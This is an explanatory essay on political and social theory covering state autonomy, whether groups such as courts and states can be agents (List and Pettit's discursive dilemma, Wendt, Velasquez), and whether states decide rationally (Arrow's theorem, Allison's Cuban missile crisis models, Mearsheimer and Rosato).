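| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
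| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

A feudal king can neither order the land reform nor enforce it. A Roman emperor can order it at once, but in distant provinces he relies on local notables to carry it out, and they are probably the people whose land he wants. In a democracy, the prime minister has to spend years getting the law through parliament and the courts, but afterwards officials can find every field and contact every owner. The Soviet leadership, which forced peasants into collective farms around 1930, had both kinds of power. Even so, Mann thinks authoritarian states probably lose some reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society in the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did.

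Mann says that writers on state autonomy usually mean despotic power. By that standard the democratic land reform shows very little autonomy, because it took years of negotiation. Skocpol, however, would call it autonomous if the idea began with officials. High infrastructural power does not show whether a state is autonomous, because a state with an excellent land registry might use it entirely on the landowners' behalf.

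Mann also wanted to explain why states have any autonomy, given that they use the same military, economic and ideological means as everybody else. Part of his answer is that complex societies need somebody to make binding rules. Another part is that states do several jobs for different groups, such as keeping order, fighting wars, maintaining roads and redistributing goods, so rulers can play one group off against another, as he says any ruthless committee chairperson can.

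Only a state organises a bounded territory from a centre. General Motors controls the assembly of cars and affects many people's lives, but it doesn't rule the territory around Detroit. Churches and classes spread across borders. Groups like these may set up a central authority because they need one, but they can't do its work themselves without changing how they are organised, so the authority is harder for them to control. Mann hypothesises from this that infrastructural power grows when territorial centralisation is useful and other groups can't provide it, and that despotic power grows when those groups can no longer control the centre they helped to create.

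Suppose, for example, that the landowners' grandfathers had asked for the land registry because they were tired of boundary disputes. They got clear titles and a court that would evict tenants who didn't pay. They also gave clerks in the capital a list of everything they owned. Two generations later, the ministry can use that list to find every estate over fifty hectares.

For most of history, rulers couldn't keep this sort of advantage. Mann estimates that before Alexander the Great an army in the Near East could march only about sixty to seventy-five miles without outside supplies, so empires had to bargain with local allies. The empires' own agents kept the land grants and the profits of office, and "disappeared" into society with them. Writing began as a tool of temple officials and later spread to traders. Mann concludes that states have no inherent, fixed degree of autonomy.

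He wasn't sure whether industrial states had escaped this cycle. The Soviet Union could control its provincial agents as no earlier empire had, but he said he didn't know whether its state stood above society or was the place where the strongest groups fought each other. Seven years later the Soviet Union broke up, and well-placed officials and managers acquired much of its property, which looks rather like the old pattern.

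Mann adds that a state can matter a great deal without being despotic. In the twelfth century even the strongest European states took less than two per cent of national output, by his estimate, and could call up armies of perhaps ten or twenty thousand for a month. Yet merchants and property owners turned to these states for military protection abroad and more elaborate laws on property and trade. As a result, the states gradually gained regular taxes and permanent officials, and economic life developed inside their borders.

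### A ministry with its own ideas

All this treats the state as one thing, but particular people in the agriculture ministry wrote the land reform. The American political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied US federal agencies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He says an agency has bureaucratic autonomy when it acts on its own aims and politicians and organised interests go along, although they would have preferred something else. Agencies gain this freedom by earning a reputation for competence and building support among many different groups, which makes overruling them politically damaging.

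Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold describe a similar case. The national government of the United States was weak and fragmented after the First World War, but they call its Department of Agriculture "an island of state strength in an ocean of weakness". When the New Deal began, the department's experts already had plans and practical experience, and they designed farm programmes that responded to a long crisis without simply giving the powerful farm groups what they asked for. The programmes then strengthened one of those groups, the American Farm Bureau Federation, so much that it gained the upper hand over federal farm policy after 1936, blocked the officials' more ambitious plans and ended the department's independence.

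In the imaginary land reform, suppose the cabinet wants only a modest scheme for uncultivated land. The ministry arrives with maps, costings and a draft bill for a cap of fifty hectares. Nobody else has any figures, and the newspapers trust the ministry's engineers because of the dams they built. The cabinet gives in. To show that it gave in, a historian needs evidence of what the ministers wanted before they saw the draft, because ministers who give in often say they agreed all along.

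In this case, the ministry is free of its own government. If every department behaved like this, the state as a whole might have only a collection of departmental policies and no policy of its own, and it would be strange to call it highly autonomous.

### Where does the state stop?

Critics of state autonomy have mostly attacked the last four senses, which all depend on telling the state apart from the groups around it.

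Pluralists, who dominated American political science in the 1950s and 1960s, saw government mainly as an arena in which interest groups compete. They would describe the land reform as a contest that the landowners lost to a coalition of tenants, manufacturers and perhaps clergy, and would treat the ministry as one more group competing. Skocpol objects that the pluralists themselves kept finding officials who took the lead. In the classic studies of New Haven, for example, Mayor Richard Lee started much of the city's urban renewal himself.

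Gabriel Almond, one of the scholars criticised for neglecting the state, replied that the earlier work had always examined how government and society affect each other, so there was nothing conceptually new in bringing the state back. He has a point about pensions in Britain, where it makes little difference whether we call the civil servants a state or an unusually well-informed interest group. It is harder to describe Peru in 1968 this way, because the officers were a group with interests but also controlled the army.

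Timothy Mitchell argues, more fundamentally, that writers such as Nordlinger and Skocpol never establish where the state ends, and avoid the problem by defining it narrowly. Nordlinger begins with the preferences of public officials, so he treats the state as separate from society before looking at any evidence. Stephen Krasner, in a book on American policy towards foreign raw materials, limited the state mainly to the White House and the State Department. He left out the Pentagon, the Treasury and the CIA because they had sometimes served narrower interests, which made the state he studied more likely to look independent.

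Mitchell finds a similar problem in Skocpol's earlier book on revolutions. Skocpol argues that the French monarchy brought on its own collapse through its appetite for war, but she says little about the merchants and financiers who might also have wanted those wars. In her detailed description, the old French state is a tangle of noble estates, town corporations and offices that people bought, rented out and bequeathed.

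His main example is Aramco, the consortium of American companies that held the exclusive rights to Saudi oil. After the Second World War the Saudis demanded that their royalty rise from 12 to 50 per cent of profits. The companies, with the State Department's help, arranged to treat the payment as a foreign tax, which they could subtract from what they owed the US Treasury. American taxpayers therefore paid for the increase, mostly without knowing it. Because Aramco was officially a private business, Washington could subsidise a friendly monarchy without a vote in Congress, and the companies kept their profits.

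Mitchell thinks the line between state and society is real, and in the Aramco case it was extremely useful. But he thinks it runs inside a single network of institutions and is produced by everyday practices. In late eighteenth-century armies, for example, officers put soldiers into barracks, drilled them in timed movements and inspected them daily, until a regiment seemed to exist apart from the men in it. A military manual of the period called such an army an "artificial machine". Passports, border fences and court procedure do something similar for the state as a whole. Mitchell calls the state the "effect" of these practices and argues against treating it as a free-standing agent.

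Mitchell would be suspicious of the earlier description of the land reform, which put landowners on one side and the state on the other. In a real country, landowners' sons may be judges and colonels, and a landowner may chair the district land court. A government office also issues the titles that make someone a private owner. Mitchell would study how the same people come to count as officials in some settings and private citizens in others, and who gains from that.

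This criticism seriously weakens Krasner's argument, because his evidence depends on where he drew the boundary. It does less damage to Trimberger, who judges autonomy by where officials come from and whom they are tied to. Her test gives a sensible answer even when the boundary is unclear. If the colonels are landowners' sons, for example, the state is not autonomous of landowners. Mitchell's argument does suggest that people have to maintain autonomy, through salaries, barracks and rules against taking gifts, and that it weakens when they stop.

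Bob Jessop, a British sociologist who reviewed this literature in *Bringing the State Back in (Yet Again)*, is best known for the view, developed from Poulantzas's later work, that the state is a social relation. On this view the state has no power of its own that it could use more or less freely. Its institutions result from past struggles and make some people's strategies easier to pursue than others', which Jessop calls strategic selectivity. Suppose that the land reform law lets owners appeal against each valuation, in writing, in the capital. This rule favours families with lawyers over tenants who can't read, even if nobody bribes a judge. Ten years later the landowners may still have half their land, even though they failed to stop the law from passing.

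Jessop's approach explains such outcomes well and avoids the puzzle of the missing boundary. It is less useful for identifying who decided on fifty hectares, because it treats the state as a relation, and a relation can't draft a bill. It matters if a handful of officials drafted the bill against nearly everybody's advice.

Neither critic's argument does much to weaken the two legal senses of autonomy. Lawyers can usually tell whether a bond is the state's debt or the minister's, even when the minister has family ties to the landowners.

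### The six senses side by side

| Sense | Free of whom | In what respect | How to tell | In the land reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Other states | Legal authority | Could a foreign government lawfully overrule it? | No occupying power ordered the law |
| Skinner's state | Rulers and ruled | Identity, debts, property | Do its obligations survive a change of both? | The state owes the bonds, whoever governs |
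| Relative autonomy | Direct control by the dominant class | Particular policies, within capitalism | Does it retreat when investment falls? | Estates go, but factories stay private |
| Autonomy from society | Classes and interest groups | Forming and pursuing goals | Did officials have the aim first, and what ties do they have? | The plan predates any union's demand |
| Despotic power (Mann) | Routine negotiation with society | Range of action | Can rulers act without bargaining? | Low, after years in parliament |
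| Bureaucratic autonomy | Politicians and organised interests | One agency's field | Did politicians defer to a plan they didn't want? | The cabinet wanted a smaller scheme |

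## Can a group of people be an agent in its own right?

Skocpol's autonomous state forms goals of its own. In the land reform, that might mean only that certain officials in the agriculture ministry wanted a cap of fifty hectares and got it, or it might mean that the state itself wanted the cap. People often talk in the second way, as when a newspaper reports that Poland wants more troops on its eastern border, but they rarely consider whether they mean it literally.

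The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that some organisations are literally agents over and above their members. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that they treat having beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on both as necessary and sufficient for agency. These conditions concern what beliefs and goals do, so they don't include having a brain or feelings.

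A court seems to qualify easily as an agent. Its written findings record what it believes happened, its job is to decide cases by law, and bailiffs enforce its orders to pay. But "the court found that the contract was valid" may just mean that most of the judges thought so. The court's beliefs would then only summarize the judges' beliefs, much as the average family's 1.7 children summarizes facts about actual families. List and Pettit's main argument is that this kind of summary can't always work.

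### Three judges

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) take their main example from legal scholars who study courts with several judges. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and he breached it (q).

| | Valid contract? (p) | Breach? (q) | Liable? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
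| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons well. But if the court votes on all three questions and records each result, it will hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable. This happens because different majorities support p and q, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

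The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conclusion, in which case the defendant is not liable. Or it can vote only on p and q and let the law determine the conclusion, in which case he has to pay. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it a discursive dilemma, because it can arise whenever a group tries to make decisions based on reasons.

In an even odder example of theirs, three workers own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet two of the three accept each condition. If the company decides by voting on the conditions separately, it will give up the pay rise even though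 every owner wanted to keep it.

The questions can come up on different days. Suppose a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending. If it has ruled out borrowing, its earlier votes already commit it to those cuts, but the members may well vote against them. Hobbes thought that an assembly speaks through the majority's votes left over once the minority's have cancelled out an equal number. This works well enough on a single question, but over several connected questions the votes left over can contradict one another.

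### Why no voting rule escapes

List and Pettit prove that replacing majority voting with another rule won't solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge a set of propositions that includes p, q, "p and q", and the denial of "p and q". They assume that every member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. A member's judgments are complete if, for each proposition, she accepts either it or its negation, consistent if she never accepts both, and deductively closed if she also accepts whatever follows from the things she accepts.

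A rule then turns the members' judgments into judgments of the group, and it has to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

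The theorem is that no rule meeting these conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat any two propositions with the same number of supporters alike. If four ministers in a cabinet of nine accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and three accept neither, then five accept p, five accept q, and five deny "p and q". The cabinet must therefore accept all three of these positions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, then by completeness it accepts "p and q", which implies p, but it has rejected p.

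The same construction works for any group with an odd number n of members, where n is at least three. In such a group, (n − 1)/2 members accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and (n − 3)/2 accept neither. When n is three, this is the bench of three judges. In a group with an even number of members, half can accept "p and q" while the other half deny it, and the group must again accept both "p and q" and its denial, or neither.

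Supermajority rules and unanimity also meet the three conditions, so they fail too. Unanimity, for example, usually leaves the group with no view. The impossibility result resembles Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining people's rankings of options.

Systematicity is the condition that people most often want to drop, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. It is not obvious why a court should treat the question of liability in the same way as the two questions it depends on. But dropping systematicity doesn't ensure that the group agrees with the majority on every question. If majorities accept p, accept q and deny "p and q", any consistent set of answers to all three must overrule at least one majority. The group can choose which majority to overrule, or it can leave a question unanswered.

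Real groups cope in several ways, which List and Pettit sort by the condition that each gives up:

- The members can talk until their views converge. If they end up on a single left-to-right scale, with the supporters of each proposition all at one end, then the majority view on everything is the view of the member in the middle, and she is consistent.
- They can give somebody authority to settle conflicts, as shareholders implicitly do with directors, subject to a revolt if the directors do it badly.
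- They can decide certain questions first and derive the others, as the court does when it votes only on p and q. This requires them to agree on which questions come first, and they may not.

### What this proves

The theorem shows that "the court believes that the defendant is liable" does not always mean "most of the judges believe it". Under the premise-driven procedure, the court holds him liable even though two of its three judges think he isn't, and the workers' company can adopt a policy that nobody in it favours.

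This doesn't show that a court has a mind. A clerk who had the judges' votes on p and q and knew the rule could work out the verdict. The court's judgments still depend entirely on what its members think and the procedure they follow, but its judgment on a particular question isn't always determined by what they think about that question.

Consistency is also not enough to make a group an agent. A club whose chairman decides everything may have consistent policies, but they are only the chairman's. List and Pettit require the members to keep to a shared way of reasoning over time, accept results they voted against, and notice when today's decision conflicts with last year's. Pettit describes such a group as having "got its act together". Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because getting one's act together looks like something only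 an agent can do, and the group is not an agent until it has done so.

Hobbes partly explains how a crowd can become a group without first having to act as one, because the parties to his covenant are separate people. One founder could also draft the rules and invite others to sign. It is harder to explain how half a dozen friends who run a food bank slowly turn into a charity without anyone drafting anything, but in that case the group probably becomes an agent gradually.

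### Does the state qualify?

The American philosopher Peter French made an influential case for corporate agents in 1979. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, he argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure made up of an organisational chart and rules for making corporate decisions. This structure subordinates the intentions and acts of individuals and combines them into a decision of the corporation. Observers can therefore redescribe "a woman in an office signed a form" as "the company bought eleven helicopters".

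This fits a state at least as well, since constitutions and procedural manuals consist almost entirely of rules for making decisions. The land reform became law because the bill had the required readings and the president signed it, and it would have become law even if half the deputies had personal reasons for supporting it. But French's structure may establish less than he wanted. It identifies whose signature counts as the state's, and Hobbes already had a theory of that, in which the state can do nothing by itself. To show that the state is also an agent, French has to show that the decisions the structure produces are coherent enough to count as beliefs and goals.

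The best-known argument in international relations that the state is an agent comes from Alexander Wendt's *The state as person in international theory* (2004). Wendt points out that nearly all scholars in the field ascribe interests and beliefs to states, though most, if pressed, say they mean only that states act as if they had them. He thinks it would be a miracle if theories built on state intentions explained so much while those intentions referred to nothing real.

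The predictive success of talk about state intentions is weaker evidence that states have intentions than it seems. Talk about the sun rising predicts the morning very reliably because it tracks the rotation of the earth, even though the sun isn't climbing. Wendt's opponents can say that talk of state intentions likewise tracks the behaviour of presidents, generals and voters.

Wendt therefore also collects objections to the view that a group's intentions are just its members' intentions and their knowledge of one another's. One is that the view is circular, because reducing a state to its citizens requires identifying the citizens, and nobody is a citizen without a state. Another is that a group's intention can survive a complete change of members. A third, which Wendt considers "arguably decisive", is that groups do things no individual can do, such as fighting wars and imposing sanctions.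 This objection is the least persuasive, because four people can lift a grand piano that none of them could lift alone, without the group being an additional lifter.

His best objection is that a group can intend something that none of its members intends. He refers here to Pettit's work on the discursive dilemma, and the three workers and their pay rise are a clear example.

Wendt's positive claim comes in a cautious and a bold version. In the cautious version, a state's intentions "supervene" on those of its members, meaning that two states whose members had identical intentions would have identical intentions themselves. But in the case of the three judges, two courts with the same judges, holding the same views, would reach opposite verdicts if one voted on the premises and the other on the conclusion. So Wendt's claim is true only if the members' intentions include their acceptance of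 a procedure.

The bolder version is that states have group minds. Wendt cites studies of navigation on a US Navy ship and of physics experiments with hundreds of participants, in which people together work out things that none of them could alone. Similarly, a state knows how to fight a modern war, although no general or minister knows everything involved. If a mind is just a system that computes, as many cognitive scientists assume, then a state has one. Somebody who rejects that assumption because they think minds involve experience will say that Wendt has only described an effective division of labour. Wendt himself thinks that states can't be conscious if everything is ultimately physical.

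Wendt wrote the article partly to answer three critics in the same issue of the *Review of International Studies*. Colin Wight accepted that a state is more than its members but held that its intentions reduce to theirs. The pay-rise case makes that position hard to defend. Patrick Jackson argued that social practices make persons, so a state is a person because people treat it as one. Wendt replied that medieval Europeans put animals on trial, with juries and punishments, and that this didn't give the animals the capacities of a defendant. In *Beware of organicism* (2004), Iver Neumann objected to comparing states with organisms. Wendt had conceded part of this. States maintain their boundaries and resist decay as organisms do, but they don't reproduce genetically and their citizens can outlive them, so he prefers to compare them with beehives.

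*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply in the same journal, argued that no state is probably ever the perfect corporate agent of Wendt's theory, and that it would be suspect if it were. The first point is right. For decades the United States government supported the price of tobacco while requiring health warnings on cigarette packets. But many smokers buy cigarettes and nicotine patches in the same week, and they are still agents. A state that contradicts itself over tobacco can likewise be an agent in its foreign policy, or in how it pays its debts. It would stop being an agent if every department went its own way on everything.

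In *The State* (2023), Pettit argues that the job of a state is to set up and maintain a regime of law, and that it does this best as a single corporate agent. Hobbes concluded from a similar view that power must not be divided, but Pettit thinks that separate bodies which check one another can still act together as one agent.

The judges' dilemma helps to explain how. A legislature that votes on hundreds of bills over the years is bound to pass some that conflict, as the party does with its budget. But under a standing legal rule, a later statute overrides an earlier one it contradicts, and in many countries a court can strike down a law that conflicts with the constitution. No minister or judge has to know or like all of the resulting laws.

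Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. A state has to be able to change its means when circumstances change, and its officials have to go along. Hobbes's theory of representation covers authorising a voice. He said much less about constructing one, because he assumed that whatever the sovereign said or a majority voted for would make sense.

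### Only members act

Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business, has made a sustained case against corporate agency. In 1983 he argued that an action belongs to whoever originates it by moving their own body. A corporation has no body, so on his view its actions belong to the employees who perform them. The corporation carries out their intentions, although it also shapes them.

*Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (Velasquez, 2003) argues that a common argument for corporate agents rests on the fallacy of division, the error of thinking that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A choir can sing a chord although no singer can. Somebody who overlooks this may reason that if a company did something that none of its employees did, an extra agent must have done it.

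Velasquez also distinguishes two kinds of intentionality. A person has intrinsic intentionality because her beliefs and purposes exist in her conscious mind. A group has only "as if" intentionality. People may attribute it to a group by analogy, as when a newspaper says that an airline is fighting for its life, or by prescription, as when a legislature decides that courts must treat companies as if they had intentions.

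National Semiconductor, an American chip maker with defence contracts, pleaded guilty in 1984 over faked tests of its products. Two workers had tried to stop the cheating. Velasquez holds that the cheating consisted only of what individuals did. Some faked results, some told them to, and some ignored it. Saying that "the company" cheated summarises their actions and may obscure who did what.

List and Pettit can accept the argument about bodies, because they think a group acts only through its members. The argument about intentions is more serious. If an intention has to exist in a conscious mind, then no state has ever intended anything, and neither has any AI system that lacks consciousness. But List and Pettit's definition requires only internal states that play the right role in producing action.

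Part of this dispute is about what "intention" should mean, which neither side can settle by argument. But Velasquez's usage has an awkward result in the case of the pay rise. Each owner intends to follow the agreed procedure, and none intends to give up the money. The company then records the decision in its minutes, budgets for it and buys the guard. Velasquez has to say that nobody intended the sacrifice, although it was about as deliberate as anything a company does.

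### Useful fictions

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of the view that group agents are fictions. The first is that talk of group agency is metaphor. The second is that the agency really belongs to particular individuals, such as a king or a board of directors. The third is that social science could do without group agents and lose nothing.

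The discursive dilemma is a fairly good reply to the second group. If the three judges were the real agents, the court's opinions should be the judges' own, but they needn't be. The dilemma is also a problem for the metaphor view, since people rely on the court's findings in literal ways, for example when they decide whether to appeal.

The third view is the hardest to answer. Lars Moen (2023) defends a version of it in *Groups as fictional agents*. He argues that analysing how individuals interact within a group undermines List and Pettit's case, so group agency can be a useful fiction but the real agents are individuals. In another paper, Moen focuses on strategic behaviour, which he thinks List and Pettit haven't fully taken into account.

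The three judges again illustrate his point. Suppose the court votes only on p and q. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, so she wants the defendant to go free. She can see that honest voting will make him liable, so she votes against the contract, which now has only one supporter, and he goes free. The verdict went this way because Judge 1 knew how her colleagues would vote and misreported her own opinion. The official record, that there was a breach but no contract, is coherent, and an observer might mistake it for the court's reasoning. Somebody who knew only the judges' honest views and the court's procedure would have predicted the opposite verdict.

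This is a difficulty for List and Pettit, because one of their main reasons for believing in group agents is that social science can't explain things properly without them. A historian studying a small body with a lot at stake, such as a war cabinet, would be foolish to consider only what "the cabinet" believed.

List and Pettit can reply that Judge 1's trick works only because the verdict follows from the court's official findings, whatever the judges privately think. Moen's explanation therefore has to mention the court's procedure and that everyone treats its results as binding. A group that reliably derives its decisions from its earlier findings is most of what they mean by an agent. Moen could answer that a procedure is only a set of expectations that individuals have about one another, and that each follows it for her own reasons.

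Neither side clearly wins this exchange, but the case for treating a group as an agent gets stronger as the group gets larger and older. A diplomat who wants to know whether a country will honour a border treaty from 1961 can't learn much from the private schemes of the people who negotiated it, most of whom are dead. She will look at the treaty, whether the country has kept its other treaties, and what its courts and foreign ministry have put on record since. In principle she could instead use facts about thousands of living officials and what each expects of the others, but nobody has ever done so, and it is hard to see how anyone would collect those facts.

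## Are states rational agents, and are AI systems?

An agent need not be very rational. Someone can have beliefs and goals, act on them, and still spend the rent money on lottery tickets. So even if the state that signed the border treaty is an agent, the diplomat can predict its behavior from its interests only if it is also fairly rational. Whether it is rational depends on what she means by "rational".

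### Coherence and good judgement

Economists usually call an agent rational if its preferences are coherent, meaning complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent with complete and transitive preferences over a list of options behaves as if it gave each option a number, called its utility, and always chose an option with the highest number.

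Risky options require two more conditions. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent who meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a minister gives a peace treaty a utility of 10, the present stalemate 4 and a war 0. A proposal with an even chance of leading to the treaty or to war has an expected utility of 5, so she should make it.

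Coherence doesn't require sensible beliefs. A king who always follows his astrologer's advice about going to war may have coherent preferences. In ordinary speech he is irrational because he lacks good judgement, which means pursuing one's goals sensibly in the light of the evidence. A family that can't consistently rank the beach, the mountains and Rome has incoherent preferences but may still plan a good holiday.

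### Three ministries and an island

Imagine a country that owns a small island near its neighbour's coast. The neighbour offers to swap the island for fishing rights or for a cheap gas contract. Three ministries decide by majority vote, and they rank the options as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Island | Fishing | Gas |
| Fisheries | Fishing | Gas | Island |
| Finance | Gas | Island | Fishing |

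Each ministry's ranking is coherent, but the cabinet's preferences form a cycle. Defence and Finance prefer the island to fishing, Defence and Fisheries prefer fishing to gas, and Fisheries and Finance prefer gas to the island. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They closely resemble the three judges' contradictory findings, with rankings in place of judgments.

The neighbour could make money out of this with what economists call a money pump. It offers the gas contract in return for the island and a fee of ten million, and Fisheries and Finance vote yes. Next it offers fishing rights in return for the gas contract and another ten million, and Defence and Fisheries agree. Finally it offers the island back for the fishing rights and ten million more, which Defence and Finance accept. The country has its island again but is thirty million poorer, which all three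 ministries think is worse than where they began.

This works only if the ministries think each swap is worth ten million and consider each offer without thinking about the next. A cabinet with any memory would probably stop after one round. An opponent could more realistically exploit the order of voting. If the neighbour has too much gas, it can offer the fishing rights first. The cabinet turns them down because it prefers the island, then gives up the island for gas. Had the gas offer come first, the cabinet would have accepted it and then swapped the gas for fishing rights.

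Richard McKelvey, an American political scientist, showed in 1976 that when policies differ along several dimensions, majority cycles usually run through almost the whole range of possible policies. Whoever controls the agenda could in principle lead voters to nearly any policy. How often this happens is less clear. William Riker argued that cycles had shaped major events in American politics, including the run-up to the Civil War. Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and found the evidence for them poor.

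### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it can't, at least if the rule has to turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking for the group. He imposed three further conditions:

- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
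- No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.

No rule meets all of these conditions, and the island example helps show why. Call a set of ministries decisive if the state adopts any preference they all share, whatever the other ministries prefer. Suppose Defence and Fisheries are decisive together. Both prefer fishing to gas, so the state does too. If the state ranks the island at least as high as fishing, then by transitivity it ranks the island above gas, which only Defence wants. If it ranks fishing above the island, it adopts a preference that only Fisheries holds. Either way, the state follows one ministry against the other two on some pair of options.

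By independence, that ministry wins on this pair whenever the votes divide in the same way, and a further step in the proof extends its power to every other pair, so it is a dictator. The three ministries together are decisive by Arrow's first condition. The same reasoning shows that either one ministry alone or some pair of them must then be decisive, so the rule always has a dictator.

States deal with this by giving up one of the conditions. If a president decides everything, the state's preferences are as coherent as the president's. Alternatively, each ministry could give two points to its best option, one to the middle and none to the worst. Points always produce a transitive ranking, and here they produce a three-way tie. But suppose the neighbour adds a smaller gas contract at the same price, which every ministry ranks just below the full one. With four options and scores from three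 down to zero, the full gas contract gets six points, fishing five and the island four. The neighbour wins the vote because it added an offer that every ministry considers worse than the original.

### Thirteen days in Cuba

The best-known study of how a real state makes decisions is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971). Allison, an American political scientist, used three models in turn to explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

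The rational actor model treats each government as one person with goals. An analyst explains an action by looking for an aim that would make it sensible. On this model, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba because it was well behind in long-range missiles, and shorter-range ones in Cuba could reach American cities. John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it was stronger than a protest and weaker than bombing, and it left the next move to Nikita Khrushchev.

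This model does not easily explain how the Soviets built the missile sites. They shipped the missiles in great secrecy but then built the sites without camouflage, in a layout that American photo analysts knew well. Allison's organisational model explains the contrast. Different organisations shipped the missiles and built the sites, and each followed its own routines. The missile crews built the sites as they did at home, where nobody needed to hide them. American routines also contributed to a delay. Officials decided in early October to photograph western Cuba, but the flight took place ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA disagreed about whose pilot should fly.

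In the governmental politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials who want different things, partly because they have different jobs. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military chiefs wanted an air strike. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at first doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. Robert Kennedy thought a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and the blockade gained support.

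Only the rational actor model gives the state a single ranking of its options. The officials in the politics model resemble the three ministries. Stephen Krasner objected that a president chooses his advisers and decides whom to listen to, so what looks like bargaining largely reflects the president's own goals. The end of the crisis supports him, because Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey without most of his committee knowing. But Krasner's objection doesn't apply to the organisational model, which can explain outcomes a leader didn't want. Khrushchev, for example, presumably didn't want his missiles photographed.

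### Mearsheimer and Rosato's fourteen decisions

Both governments may still have had good judgement, and John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato think that states usually do. Their book *How States Think* (2023) rejects expected utility as the standard of rationality, because leaders rarely have enough information to attach probabilities to outcomes and so have to rely on theories, such as the theory that states join forces against a rising power. They define a strategy as rational if it rests on "a credible theory or some combination of credible theories" (quoted in Doğan's review of the book) and results from deliberation.

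They apply this test to fourteen decisions. Ten pass, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis. The four that fail are Germany's naval strategy before 1914, Britain's reluctance to commit an army to the Continent in the 1930s, the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The summary that Tan (2023) posted on Mearsheimer's website gives their conclusion as "most states are rational most of the time".

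Fourteen decisions can't support a claim about most states, since the two scholars chose them and several are famous because others had called them irrational. The cases do show that a disastrous decision can pass the scholars' test, because the test covers only how leaders decided. That seems right, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

The word "credible" is harder to defend. According to the Independent Institute's review, a theory's credibility is a personal judgement on which people will rarely agree. Mearsheimer and Rosato exclude, for example, the theory that American troops could quickly make Iraq a democracy, but plenty of serious people believed it in 2003.

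Political psychologists have been the most hostile critics. Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Foreign Affairs* that leaders often rely on emotion and mental shortcuts. Mearsheimer and Rosato replied in *Essence of Decision Making* (2023) that she had never defined rationality. According to *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024), psychologists change particular assumptions in rational models, and the book mistakes this for a rejection of rationality altogether.

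Deliberation is also a strange requirement for a state in which one man decides. The American Conservative's review points out that even in Mearsheimer and Rosato's account, deliberation ends with a decider. Their book opens with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which they consider rational. Press reports that Vladimir Putin consulted very few people beforehand weaken that judgment more than the war's poor results do, because consultation matters under their definition of rationality.

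### Groups in the laboratory

Kennedy's team failed at the Bay of Pigs but did much better in the Cuban Missile Crisis eighteen months later, with many of the same people. The psychologist Irving Janis concluded in the 1970s that how a group discusses a problem matters a great deal. Two episodes can't settle this, but experimenters can at least give groups and individuals the same task and compare the results.

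Alan Blinder and John Morgan had students act as central bankers, alone and in groups of five. The students had to notice a hidden change in a simulated economy and adjust interest rates. The groups made better decisions and took no longer to make them. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin studied the error of judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Fewer people made this error after consulting others, and the improvement was largest when groups grew from two people to three.

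Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv compared individuals with groups of three in a bargaining game, where one side proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or gets nothing. Groups offered less and were willing to accept less, as a purely self-interested player would. But a 1996 review of the evidence on bias by Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer found that groups sometimes reduce their members' biases and sometimes amplify them, depending on the task and on how the group reaches its decision.

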